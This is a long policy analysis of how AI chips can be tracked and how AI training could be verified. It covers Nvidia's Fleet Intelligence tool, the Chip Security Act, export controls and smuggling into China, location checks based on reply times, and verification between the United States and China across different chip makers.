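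The same software can indicate a chip's location. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had built an optional feature using a chip's confidential-computing functions to check which country it is in. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that customers have to opt in, which limits the software's use against smuggling because a smuggler would not install it.

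Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge, with an integrity check based on attestation. A small program on each server collects the GPU's signed measurements, and Nvidia's online service returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request, which is more useful to a verifier than a single check at start-up, but it still relies on Nvidia throughout. It works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor the older H100 but doesn't run the integrity check on it, even though an H100 can produce a signed report through other Nvidia software.

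Fleet Intelligence collects some of the same kinds of readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognise training. But the operator manages the data, so the readings would be weak evidence against an operator who wanted to hide a training run.

In March 2026, three months after Nvidia announced the tool, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven" features into law could undermine foreign trust in American chips.

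Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, gave a different account of Nvidia's views in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises his account. Foster recalled that when his talks with Nvidia's representatives turned to the technology, they responded, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

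Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of an unrecorded conversation needs other evidence to support it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", and Nvidia had by then released a tool that could help with them. This makes Foster's account credible, but only on whether Nvidia could build such checks.

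Foster's account doesn't prove the SIA wrong. The bill would accept several methods, from inspections to signals sent by the chip, and the account doesn't make clear which ones Nvidia's representatives thought they could manage. The SIA was also speaking for companies with other chips and less software. A mandate could be easy for Nvidia to meet but difficult for a smaller maker, though the SIA's short statement gives no technical reason to think so.

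### Nvidia makes the tool compulsory for some customers

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let them verify their chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

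The requirement changes Nvidia's position more than its technology. In August 2025 the company defended software features as optional and under the user's control. A foreign neocloud still installs the software itself, but refusing to do so now breaks Nvidia's rules.

Political pressure is the most likely reason for the change. In *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that lawmakers were about to question chief executive Jensen Huang over reports that advanced chips had reached China. She also cited Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia may also have hoped its own rule would prevent a stricter law, although it said it wanted to work with Congress.

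Huang's public statements changed too. In 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, as Transformer reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia had introduced it a year earlier as a maintenance tool.

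Huang added that no company could stop smuggling alone, and his written statement neither endorsed nor opposed the Chip Security Act. He also testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. That defence depends on what the company knew. A maker that can locate its chips will find it harder to claim it didn't know when some turn up in the wrong country, so it has a reason to avoid collecting location data. But an honest maker can use that data to show that it acted when a chip went missing.

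### How many chips the tool covers

Fleet Intelligence covered "over 100,000" data-centre GPUs when Nvidia announced the new requirement. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 10 million accelerators by the end of 2025, so the tool covered roughly 1 per cent of them, or less once 2026's sales are included, and about 0.5 per cent of all makers' accelerators. Even if every covered chip were a B200, their combined computing power would equal that of about 250,000 H100s, or just over 1 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

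Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, is bigger than that, running on what Nvidia describes as hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The covered chips are also unrepresentative, because they belong to customers who chose to install the software while it was optional.

The new requirement will raise the number, but mostly among customers who are not training the largest models, because it covers neoclouds outside the United States and not the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. That makes sense for catching smugglers, who usually work through third countries, but a regulator checking large training runs would need evidence from the American companies first.

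### Objections on feasibility, security and cost

The industry's objection that location checks are untested has weakened, because researchers have now demonstrated them on H100s. Transformer explains the method. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with its built-in key. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

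A successful demonstration doesn't show that the method works on millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat it. Trade associations have asked for that kind of proof before any law passes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a "Catch-22", since nobody can test a system on a global scale without deploying it. Fleet Intelligence already covers 100,000 chips, so if Nvidia published how often the tool lost contact with a chip or gave a wrong result, lawmakers would have better evidence than either side has offered so far.

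Some data centres have no internet connection, so a remote check can't reach them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits instead. These work for any design, but sending an inspector costs more than running an automatic check.

Nvidia's security objection is stronger against some proposals than others. The company's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that any such access creates a single point of failure. The comparison doesn't fit a location check, which gives nobody access to the data on a chip and can't turn the chip off.

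The comparison better fits a bill that Foster told MIT Technology Review he would introduce in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. A stolen signing key or a failed licence server could then stop chips that their owners were using lawfully. Foreign buyers who suspect that tracking will lead to remote control can point to this plan, even though the Chip Security Act doesn't require a kill switch.

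Cost is the weakest objection, at least for location checks. Transformer cites estimates from the think tank IAPS that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million and that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers around the world, at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. If AMD paid the higher figure alone, it would come to about $16 for each of the 800,000 accelerators it sold between January 2024 and September 2025. Makers could pay less by sharing servers or renting existing ones.

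Time may be a bigger constraint than money. The bill would give makers 180 days to comply, while a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. IAPS estimates that a software approach could be ready in as little as six months, because the keys are already in Nvidia's chips. A maker whose chips lacked such keys would have to wait for its next design.

These costs are tiny compared with the sales at risk. Losing 0.1% of its revenue from China in the year to January 2025 would have cost Nvidia $17 million, more than the highest estimate for the firmware update and a year of servers combined. Nvidia therefore has far more reason to worry about losing its customers' trust than about the cost of the checks.

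## What has export-control enforcement shown about rules that depend on the chip?

American export controls have shown that chip makers redesign their products around legal limits, and that a government can easily lose track of chips after they are sold. Nvidia designed several chips to fall just outside the limits, and smugglers moved restricted chips into China, probably hundreds of thousands of them. Congress is now close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Those checks would help investigators find smuggled chips, but they can't show who is using a chip or what it is computing.

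### Limits and the chips designed around them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called Total Processing Performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

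Nvidia had to change only one of those numbers, the link speed, to keep selling to China. Within about a month it had a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the same TPP and links of 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, an H100 with slower links. These chips were still good enough to train a leading model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3.

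In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the condition on links, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip. It also introduced a limit on performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this limit, a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from many small chips, each with a TPP below 4,800.

A second, lower tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9. It fell just outside both parts of the tier.

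| Nvidia chip | TPP | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it could read its memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with 3,350. That makes it useful for generating text, which is often limited by memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. In July the government agreed to grant licences.

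The limits rose again in January 2026, when the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies comfortably, while AMD's MI325X qualifies with a TPP only about 80 below the limit. The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips' capabilities before shipment, so the government doesn't have to rely on the maker's datasheet.

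A limit defined by specifications applies to any maker's chip, which is useful when there are many chip designs. But designers can get under the limit by reducing the specifications it covers. Nvidia produced at least three extra designs in response to the American limits, and a verifier would need reference values and peak speeds for each of them. If a treaty set its own hardware limits, every maker it covered could be expected to respond the same way.

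The H200 rules also had less effect than either side might have expected. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s would help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term without changing China's effort to build its own chips. Beijing then limited imports itself. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. By Epoch AI's measure, those chips equal about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s.

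### How restricted chips reach China

Nobody now seriously disputes that chips are smuggled. Even Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged it to senators in December 2026. The Justice Department had already announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. If each chip cost $30,000, the scheme involved about 5,300 chips, more than the 3,800 H100s that could exceed the training limit in Shavit's example.

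The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise said that indictments and journalists' investigations had revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers must then estimate how much smuggling remains hidden. If they assume that investigators have missed 90 per cent of it rather than 50 per cent, the same evidence gives a total five times as high.

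Feldgoise explained that the chips are hard to track because American companies design most of them but factories abroad make them, which gives American police few chances to intervene. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of which could divert it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examined the ownership of a company that had imported $4.6 billion of chips.

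The case of Megaspeed, a former Nvidia customer in Singapore, shows that even on-site inspections can be inconclusive. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine some equipment, but that he believed it had not diverted chips to China. The inspections gave Nvidia a reason to stop selling but didn't establish whether any chips had gone to China.

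Most of the public evidence has come from ordinary investigation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, uses trade records, intelligence, tips from companies and checks on foreign buyers. American officials have also hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers work with any type of chip, but only until someone removes them.

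Huawei allegedly used a different kind of evasion, obtaining more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Tracking functions in Nvidia's products could not have revealed this, because the deception was about who was ordering the chips. To detect it, TSMC would have had to identify its real customer.

### Using reply times to locate a chip

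Location verification times a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place. If the message takes *t* milliseconds to go out and come back, the chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = 300 km × *t* ÷ 2

because light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Transformer gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Mainland China is more than 1,800 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply to a server there within 12 milliseconds would prove that the chip was not in mainland China.

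However, a slow reply can come from a chip that has not moved. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow a straight line, and network equipment adds delays. A chip in Kota Kinabalu, in the Malaysian part of Borneo, is about 1,600 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur. Its reply would take at least 16 milliseconds by fibre, so it would fail the 12-millisecond test without having left Malaysia. A second server in Borneo would solve this problem, which is why a worldwide system needs many servers.

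An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. GPS signals, by contrast, are too weak to pass through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer points out. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* favours timing the replies for similar reasons, although this gives a less precise location.

The timing shows only that something holding the chip's secret key is nearby. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that an attacker with physical access might extract the key. They propose identifying the chip by its hardware characteristics instead.

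Even knowing roughly where chips are would help BIS. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that the bureau "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are abroad. With location checks, it could focus on the chips that had not been confirmed to be in the right country.

### CSET's assessment

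In September 2026, CSET published a detailed study of these methods, *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It concludes that location verification would improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

The researchers compared five groups of methods:

- visits by inspectors
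- inspections by post
- inspections by video
- software that keeps an inventory of the chips
- geolocation, which includes GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies

Each method was judged on whether its results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate.

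CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of timed replies and physical inspections. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Timed replies also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because each extra chip adds little work for the servers, while inspectors have to visit more sites. The finding depends on the model's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, a modest error in one assumption is unlikely to change it.

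CSET still recommends keeping inspectors to follow up suspicious results. Suppose, for example, that smugglers have diverted 10,000 of a million exported chips, and that all 10,000 fail the test. If 1 per cent of the other chips also fail, because of a slow network or a power cut, that adds 9,900 false alarms, about half of all failures. Only a visit or other evidence could then show which chips had been diverted. Since chips sit together in data centres, one visit could resolve thousands of cases.

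CSET values the system for producing leads and for making smuggling more expensive, since smugglers would have to spend money to defeat it. Feldgoise said nobody can know how many smugglers the extra cost would deter. He also said enforcement will never stop smuggling completely and aims to break up the large networks.

CSET recommends introducing the system in stages. At first, companies could choose any method that met the four criteria, which would give them time to develop and test it. BIS could then require the best method or continue to allow several. One organisation should be responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales. That organisation could be BIS, the chip's designer or a trusted third party.

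CSET prefers to have an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker that ran its own checks could lose a customer each time it reported a missing chip. The conflict could be sharper for Google or Amazon, because the company may have designed the chips, own the data centre and use the chips itself. An independent operator would help with all the makers, but each maker would still have to supply chips that can sign a reply.

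CSET's proposals apply to all chip designers, but the published demonstrations used Nvidia's H100, as Dorsey (2026) notes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Another maker's chip would need a protected key, firmware or software that could answer quickly, and a network connection. The flexible first stage that CSET recommends would let makers whose chips lack these features use physical inspections. But BIS would then have frequent automatic checks on some designs and only occasional visits for others.

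### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House has its own version. The text has changed several times since then.

The original bill, published by the House Select Committee on China, covered chips by export class, regardless of maker, along with computers containing them. The main class, 3A090, is defined by the TPP and density limits, so the bill applied to AMD's most powerful accelerators as well as Nvidia's, and to any TPU in the same class that Google exported. But a chip designed to fall just outside the limits, as the H20 was, would also be exempt from the location-check requirement.

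The bill defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. A later draft, published by the House Rules Committee, gave examples that don't depend on the chip, including regular audits at the buyer's site and certificates from a company headquartered in the United States. Under the current plan, the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to require.

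The law would work with many chip designs because it accepts evidence that varies widely in strength. An H100 that signs a reply every day gives the government much better evidence than a yearly certificate from the company that sold it. Huang's testimony about Megaspeed illustrates why such certificates are weak, since a seller may sincerely believe that a customer is honest and be wrong.

The deadline has also changed. The original bill gave companies 180 days, but the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The text Huizenga proposed for the annual defence bill in June 2026 also set a one-year deadline, and it covers chips exported or re-exported to a foreign country, or transferred within one. The rule would therefore not cover chips already abroad unless someone moved them to a new owner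 or country.

Even a year is too short to redesign a chip, so makers would have to rely on features already in their chips or on inspections. The committee's text allows for this by requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time. That wording protects makers whose chips lack suitable features, but it could also let them argue that very little is feasible.

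Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, and the Commerce Department could still choose surprise visits, but the criticism is sound. Shavit's inspection formula also works only if the owner cannot predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

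The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS. Under one clause, nobody may read the law as requiring a kill switch or a geofencing mechanism, which would limit what a chip can do outside an approved area. A maker could still add either one voluntarily. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill that quotes this clause, therefore overstates it in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

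The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031. The estimate excludes whatever companies might spend on new firmware, servers or site visits.

By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving it into the National Defense Authorization Act with two other bills on technology exports to China. Congress has passed the defence act every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed on 3 December, after House and Senate leaders had agreed to it. As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted on it.

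Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, summarised the purpose of the Chip Security Act by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bill is weaker than that, since it would allow inspections instead of tags.

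### Using a chip without moving it

A Chinese company can also use a restricted chip without importing it, by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. Every chip there could pass a daily location check, because it would be where the exporter said it was.

The Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a new rule in November 2026 (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). It took effect on 19 November. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

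Officials enforcing the rule have to know who a data centre's customers are and how much computing each one receives. A chip's attestation report contains neither fact, so the evidence has to come from the cloud company's accounts, contracts and identity checks. The company can keep these records in the same way for any kind of chip.

Those records can be false or incomplete. A Chinese company could rent through a foreign subsidiary or a reseller, much as smugglers buy chips through intermediaries. In a data centre with several chip designs, deciding whether the Chinese share was "significant" would also require a fair way to add up the chips' computing.

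Even the customer's nationality doesn't determine which models benefit from the chips. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models spread. An American or European company can run a published Chinese model for its own customers on lawfully owned chips. The chip, the data center and the customer may then all comply with rules aimed at Chinese companies.

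### What carries over to checking training

A chip's timed reply to a location check would be the same whether it was training a language model, simulating the climate or doing almost nothing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection to the Chip Security Act, noting that the same server in Singapore could serve very different users. The objection is fair against anyone who presents location checks as proof of proper use, but it is weaker against a bill aimed at smuggling, because enforcers first need to know which country a chip is in.

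Location checks could still help verify training runs. Shavit's scheme samples chips at random from a register, and the sample is misleading if some of the registered chips have disappeared. Regular replies to location checks would show which chips were still present and where inspectors should look for them, and would reveal when a large group stopped responding. Inspectors would still need logs, attestation or recomputation to find out what the chips had done.

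Checks on training runs would have to catch a larger share of violations than export enforcement does. Export controls can succeed by making chips scarcer and more expensive in China, even if many still get through, but a limit on training can fail because of one hidden cluster. Suppose that 450,000 smuggled chips were each as fast as an H100, and that a new system found 90 per cent of them. That would be a great success for export enforcement, but the remaining 45,000 would still be nearly 12 times the number needed for a forbidden run in Shavit's example.

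Another difference is coverage, since the Chip Security Act concerns chips sent abroad. It would not cover American companies' training at home, where most of the largest runs probably take place. It also would not cover the accelerators that Huawei makes and sells within China. American law can require a location check on those chips only if their maker or owner is under American jurisdiction.

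## Can states verify each other's training when each uses its own chips?

Rival states cannot yet verify each other's training. Attestation alone would not be enough, because each side would have to trust signatures from the other's chip makers. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They assumed that some of the computing would be secret military work, which makes their estimate more cautious. Their plans rely heavily on equipment and buildings that both sides can inspect, since neither side can fully inspect the other's finished chips.

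### Why neither side would accept the other's signatures

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a Chinese company trains a model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Suppose also that the Ascends can sign reports as Nvidia's chips do. An American inspector finds the signatures valid, which shows that Huawei vouches for the chips and their firmware. But the Chinese government could have ordered Huawei to sign firmware that leaves some work out of its logs, and the reports would still pass the inspector's check. A Chinese inspector would have the same doubt about reports from Nvidia's chips or Google's TPUs.

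Ansari considers this kind of interference a more serious threat than physical attacks on chips. Even a powerful state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one at a time, but a hidden weakness added during design, fabrication or packaging can affect a whole production run. A state whose own companies make the chips is well placed to add one.

The Chinese company could use Nvidia chips instead. American inspectors would then have less reason to doubt the signatures, but the company might fear that the chips would leak its secrets or someone abroad could disable them. China's internet regulator raised similar suspicions about Nvidia's H20 in 2025. Each side would rather depend on its own chip makers, which makes the other side suspicious.

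Neither government can solve this through its own laws. Congress could require Nvidia, AMD and Google to add a logging function, but it has no such power over Huawei, and Beijing has none over Google's data centres in America. A government can set conditions for chips sold in its own market, but that gives it little influence when few chips cross the border. Harack and colleagues expect that new on-chip functions might need both Nvidia and Huawei to participate actively. Each government would have to require its own chipmakers to add an agreed function, and the other would need a way to check that they had built it properly.

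### Designs that both sides can examine

Both sides could open their chip designs and firmware to each other's experts. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code at tightly controlled sites, which provides some precedent. Inspectors could learn from the source code what the firmware is supposed to do, but they would still have to confirm that the chips run that code and that the circuits match the disclosed designs.

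Harack and colleagues doubt that states would let foreign inspectors check the accelerators themselves. To check a chip properly, inspectors would have to follow its design and manufacture, which could reveal the trade secrets of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The companies' home governments would treat that as an economic risk and possibly a military one.

A simple verification device, such as a network monitor, would be easier to share. It doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could design its chip together and supervise production at an older factory. They could also scan the finished chip, because laboratories can reliably image simple chips with large features. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying anyone who finds a serious flaw. A chip simple enough to inspect would be much slower than a modern accelerator, so it would have to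 work alongside one, as in the FlexHEG proposal.

Designing the processor jointly would not remove all suspicion. Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that one side might build a weakness into the shared processor or its enclosure and later use it to extract the secret key.

American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 depended partly on equipment that let the United States check whether missiles leaving a Soviet facility were a permitted type or a banned type that closely resembled it. Work on the equipment began years before the two countries signed. Before the treaty, each side had verified nuclear agreements only with its own means, such as satellites.

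This experience shows that rivals can agree on shared measuring equipment, but the task was narrower than checking AI training. Inspectors at a factory gate could tell which type of missile was leaving, whereas an AI chip can run any program after it leaves the factory. The verification rules for the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty filled 500 pages, so negotiating separate procedures for several chip designs could take a long time.

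### Taking sample chips apart

Inspectors could also pick chips at random and take them apart. A laboratory would photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, remove it, and repeat this for each layer below. A modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could recover the whole design this way. They know of no method that would leave the chip usable, and no way to prove that two chips are identical.

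Sampling could still catch an owner who had altered many chips. If the owner in Shavit's example had altered all 3,800 chips used in the forbidden run, out of 100,000 in total, inspectors would need to destroy 78 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 a chip, that would cost about $2.3 million.

The calculation assumes that the laboratory would recognise an altered chip. Recognising one would be much harder if the maker had put the same hidden function into every chip, because comparing chips would show no difference. The laboratory would have to find the function by examining the circuits, and would need the maker's design files to know what belonged there. Sampling therefore works better against a dishonest owner than against a state that controls the chip maker.

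Harack and colleagues add that sampling gives little protection where a single altered chip can do serious harm, for example by exposing secrets inside a supposedly secure cluster. Each chip design would also need its own samples and design files.

### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides jointly inspect and guard, preferably in a third country. It extends Shavit's idea of a sealed cluster, and would work like this:

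1. During training, equipment in the developer's data centre computes hashes of the data, code and results.
2. The other state receives the hashes.
3. The developer later sends the original material to the neutral site in encrypted form.
4. Computers there confirm that the material matches the hashes and test whether the training followed the rules.
5. Both states receive the result, and the site deletes the material.

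If the automatic tests were inconclusive, human assessors could study the material inside the site and report only whether it complied. They might then have to accept limits on where they could work or travel, because they would remember what they had seen.

Only the neutral site strictly needs confidential computing, which helps when hardware is mixed. In the developer's own data centre, a jointly trusted network device could produce the hashes instead, so an accelerator with no usable secret key could still take part.

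The neutral site can use any computer to check whether a dataset contains forbidden material. To repeat the training and confirm that it produced the declared weights, however, the site would probably need clusters of both American and Chinese accelerators, since no one has published a way to match results from Huawei's Ascends on other chips. Each country's secrets would stay on its own kind of chip, but the other country would have to trust that chip's results.

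Harack and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator might hide information in the last digits of numbers, where a verifier expects random error. The hidden information would be harder to notice if the verifier also had to tolerate rounding differences between chip designs.

Security is the largest obstacle to a neutral site. According to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and there is no publicly known solution. They consider the site's feasibility a major uncertainty for AI verification as a whole. Scher and Thiergart think governments might guard their AI code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons, and that a trusted site could require new AI hardware.

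The host country could also seize the site, so each side might insist on being able to wipe or destroy the computers. But if two states trusted the arrangement, they could gradually move more of their ordinary AI work there. A state that left the agreement would then lose those chips, which would give it a reason to stay.

### Limiting chips that nobody can check

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would move chips into monitored facilities and switch off any that inspectors could not check. Scher and Thiergart see shutdown as suitable for an emergency or a transition, but harmful over longer periods because it may stop valuable or even critical work.

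A less drastic proposal is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly share updates to the weights, so the limit would slow the run severely. A group could still answer customers' questions in text, because that requires little outside communication. Inspectors and cameras could confirm that nobody had changed the cables, without examining the developer's code.

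This method doesn't need a chip maker's signature, so it is one of the best suited to a world with many chip designs. The limit would still have to reflect each chip's computing power. On paper, 128 of Google's TPU v7 chips match about 290 H100s, while 128 Ascends of average computing power equal roughly 70.

Its main weakness is that developers are learning to train with less communication. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and research that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a state might accept a slow and wasteful training run that a company would reject. The limit would also obstruct permitted work with images and video, which involve much more data than text.

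### Which parts of the task depend on the chip

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips compliant, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. Their analysis applies to any AI accelerator, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Hardware heterogeneity affects the three tasks very differently.

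Hardware heterogeneity matters most for keeping monitored chips compliant, because attestation, operation counts, recomputation and power measurements all need separate work for each chip design. Inspectors, cameras and complete shutdown need much less design-specific work.

Tracking new chips depends more on where they are made than on how they are designed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a factory for advanced AI chips in secret, because these factories are too large and complex. The problem is therefore access to known factories, above all those in China.

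Finding hidden chips is the verification task that depends least on chip design, because every large cluster needs electricity and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect it to be the first task to fail. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, although that figure comes from a single study. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

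The 3,800 H100s in Shavit's example would use about 4 megawatts, which is already below the reliable range. The draft treaty sets a much stricter limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 380 H100s could exceed in 30 days. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could escape detection if a state hides them.

Better verification features would not help with chips that a state never declared. The draft treaty therefore asks states to use their intelligence services to estimate each other's computing power before the agreement takes effect. The estimates would have to cover both countries, since China would have as much reason to suspect a secret American cluster as the United States would have to suspect a Chinese one.

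### Chips already in use

When an agreement took effect, millions of accelerators would lack features suitable for verification. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could begin with the newest chips and add older ones later. The risk depends on how much computing power is left out. If an agreement covered 80 per cent of the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, it would leave out about 200,000, more than 50 times the number in Shavit's example.

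States could instead fit older chips with FlexHEG enclosures. Scher and Thiergart estimate the enclosures would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install. Installers would need physical access to each chip, so this approach also depends on finding the chips.

Building new functions into accelerators would take longer. Ansari adopts an estimate from Aarne and colleagues that development and wide adoption together would take five and a half to eight years. If work began in January 2027, the functions would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

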